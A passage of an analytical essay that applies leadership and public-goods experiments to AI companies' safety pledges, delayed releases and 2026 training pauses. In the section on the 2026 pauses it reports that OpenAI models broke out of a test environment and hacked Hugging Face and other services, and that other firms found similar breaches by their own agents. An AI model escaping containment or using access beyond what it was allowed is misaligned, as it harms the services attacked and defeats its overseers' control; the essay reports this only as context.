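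Talk did not reduce spending when leaders received the whole prize and could divide it as they wished. These leaders talked less about low spending and gave more of the prize to followers who had bought more tickets, which rewarded escalation.

The effect of talk may also depend on who hears it. Heine and Riedl describe a contest experiment by Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) in which each group's strength depended on its weakest member. Talk between the rival groups lowered effort and raised earnings. Talk within each group raised effort and lowered earnings, because better coordination made both groups stronger competitors.

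A leader's visible example can escalate or restrain spending in a contest, because followers tend to follow it. When the leaders could chat, followers copied them at least as closely as before, buying 0.40 extra tickets for each one the leader bought, but the leaders tended to buy fewer.

However, a group that cuts back alone can expect to lose tokens. Suppose both groups buy 360 tickets and then one cuts back to 120. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 25%, so each member saves 60 tokens but loses 120 in expected winnings. If the rival group cuts back too, everyone gains 60. In the versions where leaders could not talk to each other, Heine and Riedl found no sign that leaders spent less after the rival group had spent less. A leader's example influenced followers in the same group, but there was little reason to expect the rival group to copy it.

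## AI developers' safety statements and delayed releases

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety statements, and some have postponed or restricted their models. Anthropic hopes rivals will copy its precautions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push the others to adopt them.

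Applying the leadership experiments to these companies takes four premises:

1. Restraint by one developer benefits all developers, while the cost falls on the one that shows it.
2. A public statement about safety is like a leader's nonbinding message.
3. A delayed or restricted release is like a contribution that followers see before they choose.
4. Rival developers respond to a leader much as the participants in the experiments did.

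If all four hold, a company that delays a model could expect some rivals to hold back too.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner took a similar view in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They define a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down, so even a promise can be a costly signal if breaking it would hurt the speaker enough. One of their examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released a comparable one, which they interpret as a signal of restraint.

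### Who gains when one company holds back

A leader's gift in the standard game benefits every follower. An AI developer's restraint could similarly benefit its rivals if it lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt every company. But rivals may also take customers, staff and a technical lead from the developer while it waits, much as a group that cut its spending alone in the contest experiment could expect to lose tokens to its rival.

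Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is almost half its lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The company has a commercial interest in arguing against a lone pause, but it may still be right.

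If one AI developer's pause achieves little unless its rivals also pause, the payoffs resemble those in the weakest-link game, where anything a member gives above the lowest contribution is wasted. But a player in that game does best by contributing when everyone else does, whereas an AI developer whose rivals have all paused may do best by racing ahead. A company that pauses alone could therefore achieve little and also give its rivals a reason to race ahead.

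The first premise is more plausible for precautions that one company can afford. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy, it reported that it had put one set of safeguards in place on its own at reasonable cost, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It feared that stricter levels would be impossible without collective action, and cited a report in which RAND judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible." Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

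### Calls to slow down and promises to the White House

Some company statements closely resemble a leader's recommendation. In September 2026, OpenAI publicly called for someone to slow the AI race, as Curi, Mills and Fried report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported "pacing" AI development and acknowledged that shifting toward safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

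Such calls do not bind the speaker. Amodei had also asked the whole industry to slow down that month. Soon afterward, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources as saying that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before Anthropic's own stock market listing. A company may, without contradiction, want a general slowdown and refuse to slow down alone, but considering a launch gives rivals a reason to discount its call.

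Companies have also made more specific promises, including the voluntary commitments on AI that several made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores them on what they have done since. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%.

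These scores do not measure how often companies broke their promises. Many of the commitments were vague, and nobody set up a way to monitor them or to tell the public what the companies had done. A low score may mean that a company did little or that it published little. There is also no baseline, so a company with a high score might have taken the same steps without promising anything. In Barrett and Dannenberg's pledge experiment, by contrast, participants could see how many chips each group member had given.

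### A pledge to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic went further than most developers in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

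On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped that pledge. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's other reasons were that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and that governments had moved slowly.

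The version in force since July 2026 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them and will delay until it can.
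- If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a written form of conditional cooperation, but its condition is stricter than those in the contribution tables that Fischbacher and Gächter collected. People in that experiment typically gave a little when the others gave a little, whereas Anthropic's obligation to delay for this reason does not apply if even one relevant competitor lacks strong safety measures.

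By its own account, Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the levels that would have been hardest to meet. This differs from how leaders in Berlin broke their pledges, because a leader who had announced €10 could not withdraw the announcement before choosing what to give. Followers have even less reason to rely on a promise that the speaker can revise when it becomes hard to keep.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In Berlin, too, a false announcement seemed to damage trust in later leaders. But one blogger's account of opinion can't show how far trust fell or whether any rival weakened its own pledge as a result.

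*Decoding Intentions* would count the pledge as a costly signal only if withdrawing it would hurt Anthropic. Anthropic was criticized for withdrawing it, but the prospect of criticism was not enough to keep the pledge in place.

### What a delay looks like from outside

A leader's contribution in the laboratory is easy to interpret because followers see the exact amount, know what it cost the leader and know that the leader cannot take it back. Delayed releases by AI developers rarely meet these conditions.

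#### OpenAI's open-weight model

In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone could download and run, and gave a different reason each time. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reports that the model was due in June, but Altman delayed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing."

In July, the week before the model was due, Altman postponed its launch again, this time for more safety tests. Aidan Clark, who led the research, noted that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once it was released, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5, as Goldman reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). That was roughly three weeks after the planned July date.

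Both delays looked the same to a rival, because in each case the model did not appear. Only Altman's explanations, which were cheap talk, distinguished the technical delay from the safety delay. The safety reason was plausible, since a company has more cause to test a model that it can't withdraw after release, but a rival who doubted OpenAI's statements had no independent reason to believe it.

How much the developer lost by delaying is unknown, but it probably lost little direct revenue, because people can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. The delay did not stop competitors from launching models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K2 model in the same week, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Moonshot had presumably planned that launch already, so it is weak evidence of how the company would have responded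 to a longer delay.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a costly deed, because the model was finished and outsiders were using it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. It said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

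Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published such a document for a model it wasn't selling.

The revenue that Anthropic gave up is unknown, but it promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value because they pay for its own product, and some of the firms that use them may become paying customers.

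Restricting a model can also advertise it. InfoQ (2026) describes an online discussion in which people asked whether the announcement was marketing and recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first withheld over safety concerns. A company may hold back a model because it is dangerous and also benefit from telling everyone how powerful it is. In that case, the restriction is good evidence of the danger but weaker evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety.

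It is unclear whether the example influenced anyone. Only a rival that had a model with similar abilities could copy it, by withholding that model.

#### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, remained on hold (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that the company had not paused all research, training or products.

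OpenAI also had evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The company's published framework required it to slow down in that case, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. So by pausing, OpenAI was partly keeping an earlier promise, although it was rewriting the framework at the time.

One publicly known cost is that of OpenAI's new monitoring system. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and that OpenAI said it would not charge customers for this. The total increase depends on how much work the system covers. If it covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the overall increase would be about 2%. The pause did not keep GPT-6 Astra off the market for long, since OpenAI launched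 it within about a month of the announcement.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic would use the time to protect the weights and improve the models' alignment, roughly how well they follow people's intentions and values, and would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Constantin adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, and that this had delayed some launches.

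Pausing releases keeps finished models from customers now, whereas delaying training postpones a product that does not yet exist. Rivals also cannot check from outside whether training would otherwise have begun in November.

On the day of the announcement, much of Anthropic's six-week delay still lay ahead. The company could resume early, so that part of the delay was only a statement of intent. OpenAI's account of its completed two-week pause was more like the reports in the Tilburg experiment, where leaders who said "I have contributed" often had not. Outsiders learned about both actions mainly through statements, though neither comparison implies that the companies were lying.

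*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that build its models, to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Yet its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

If investors expected the delay to raise profits, it was not a sacrifice for the shareholders. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what they expected. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and unconfirmed rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful. Still, the rise in the share price is a reason not to assume that a delay must be expensive just because the company says so.

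### Public evidence and private evidence

Safety measures are even harder to observe than delays. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, but its policy lets it leave sensitive details out of the public version. A rival who reads only that version could therefore judge the company's safety measures too favorably.

Rivals can't see the full risk report, but external reviewers can partly fill that gap. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and say publicly whether the missing material affects their disagreements with the company. This is a form of observability, though rivals have to rely on the reviewer's account.

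### Do rivals follow?

The clearest case of rivals following a leader is the spread of written safety frameworks. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. That fits with a leader influencing its rivals, but the companies also faced common pressure from governments, including the White House, in 2023. Publishing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, since a framework is largely a way of making promises.

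Amodei describes a mechanism other than conditional cooperation. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down about their reason. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his recollection rather than a count, but the mechanism makes sense because even a selfish rival has a reason to copy a precaution that attracts talented staff.

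A precaution that pays for itself is easy for rivals to copy, but it reveals little about whether the leader would make a sacrifice. An expensive pause reveals more but gives a selfish rival no reason to pause too. Public goods experiments test only examples that cost the leader money, so they provide little evidence about a Race to the Top in which developers adopt precautions to compete for recruits.

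The events of August and September 2026 look more like leadership by deeds. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and hoped rivals would follow, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. Anthropic at first said it did not need to slow down. By September 2 it had revealed a temporary pause in some advanced training, becoming the second of the leading developers to do so, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

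Anthropic may have paused because OpenAI did, but a simpler explanation is its concerns about attacks by its own AI agents. Dupré reports that after news of the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta discovered similar breaches. Companies that find the same problem may take the same step without following each other's example.

OpenAI's disclosure could still have helped by prompting others to look for breaches. This resembles Hermalin's theory of the informed leader, except that rivals could check their own systems instead of inferring the danger from OpenAI's willingness to pause.

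It is too early to judge the response to Anthropic's November delay. On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Given the timing, it was probably not a response to the delay, and it did not announce a matching one. A day earlier, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited the recent progress of its Gemini models to AI that helps improve AI. Amodei was asking Congress to limit that process.

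AI companies also differ from the experiments' participants in ways that could help or hinder a leader. There are few of them, and in the pooled data leaders helped most in small groups. They deal with one another repeatedly, so they can reward and punish each other. But they have their own researchers and private test results, which makes a rival's example less informative. Their executives must answer to investors, so a chief executive who would like to reciprocate may not be free to. Antitrust law may also stop companies from agreeing on a joint slowdown, which leaves each to guess whether the others will follow.

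Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. He argued during OpenAI's slowdown that people would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge. There is little reason to disagree so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work, but neither pause clearly caused another company to stop.

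### How to recognize a costly delay

A delay is stronger evidence of restraint if the company could have gone ahead with the release. Finished test results or a schedule it had given to an outside evaluator would show that it could. The July 2025 launch date shows that OpenAI expected the model to be ready, but not that it was ready.

Outsiders would also need to know what work a pause stopped. If a company pauses a training run but uses the chips to train another model, it gives up much less than if the chips sit idle or run safety tests. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could in principle check how the chips are used and whether employees moved to safety work stay there.

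The cost of a delay should be large after subtracting what the company gains. Lost sales add to the cost, while favorable publicity, easier recruitment and a higher share price offset it. Evidence from several delays would be more useful than one morning's share price, especially if some companies delayed for technical reasons and others for safety.

How a delay ends may be the best evidence of why the company delayed. An ordinary delay ends when the product is ready or a competitor's launch makes waiting expensive. A company that is delaying for safety should name in advance the test its protections must pass, and keep waiting if they fail. If a rival releases a better model in January and Anthropic extends its delay anyway because its security is still inadequate, that would be much stronger evidence of a safety motive than the original six-week delay.

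To show that a rival followed the leader, observers would need evidence that it had planned to go ahead, learned of the leader's delay and then changed its plans. Internal schedules could provide this evidence, as could a public commitment to wait as long as the leader does, if outsiders could check whether the rival kept it. The case would be stronger if the rival had suffered no similar incident and faced no new regulation.
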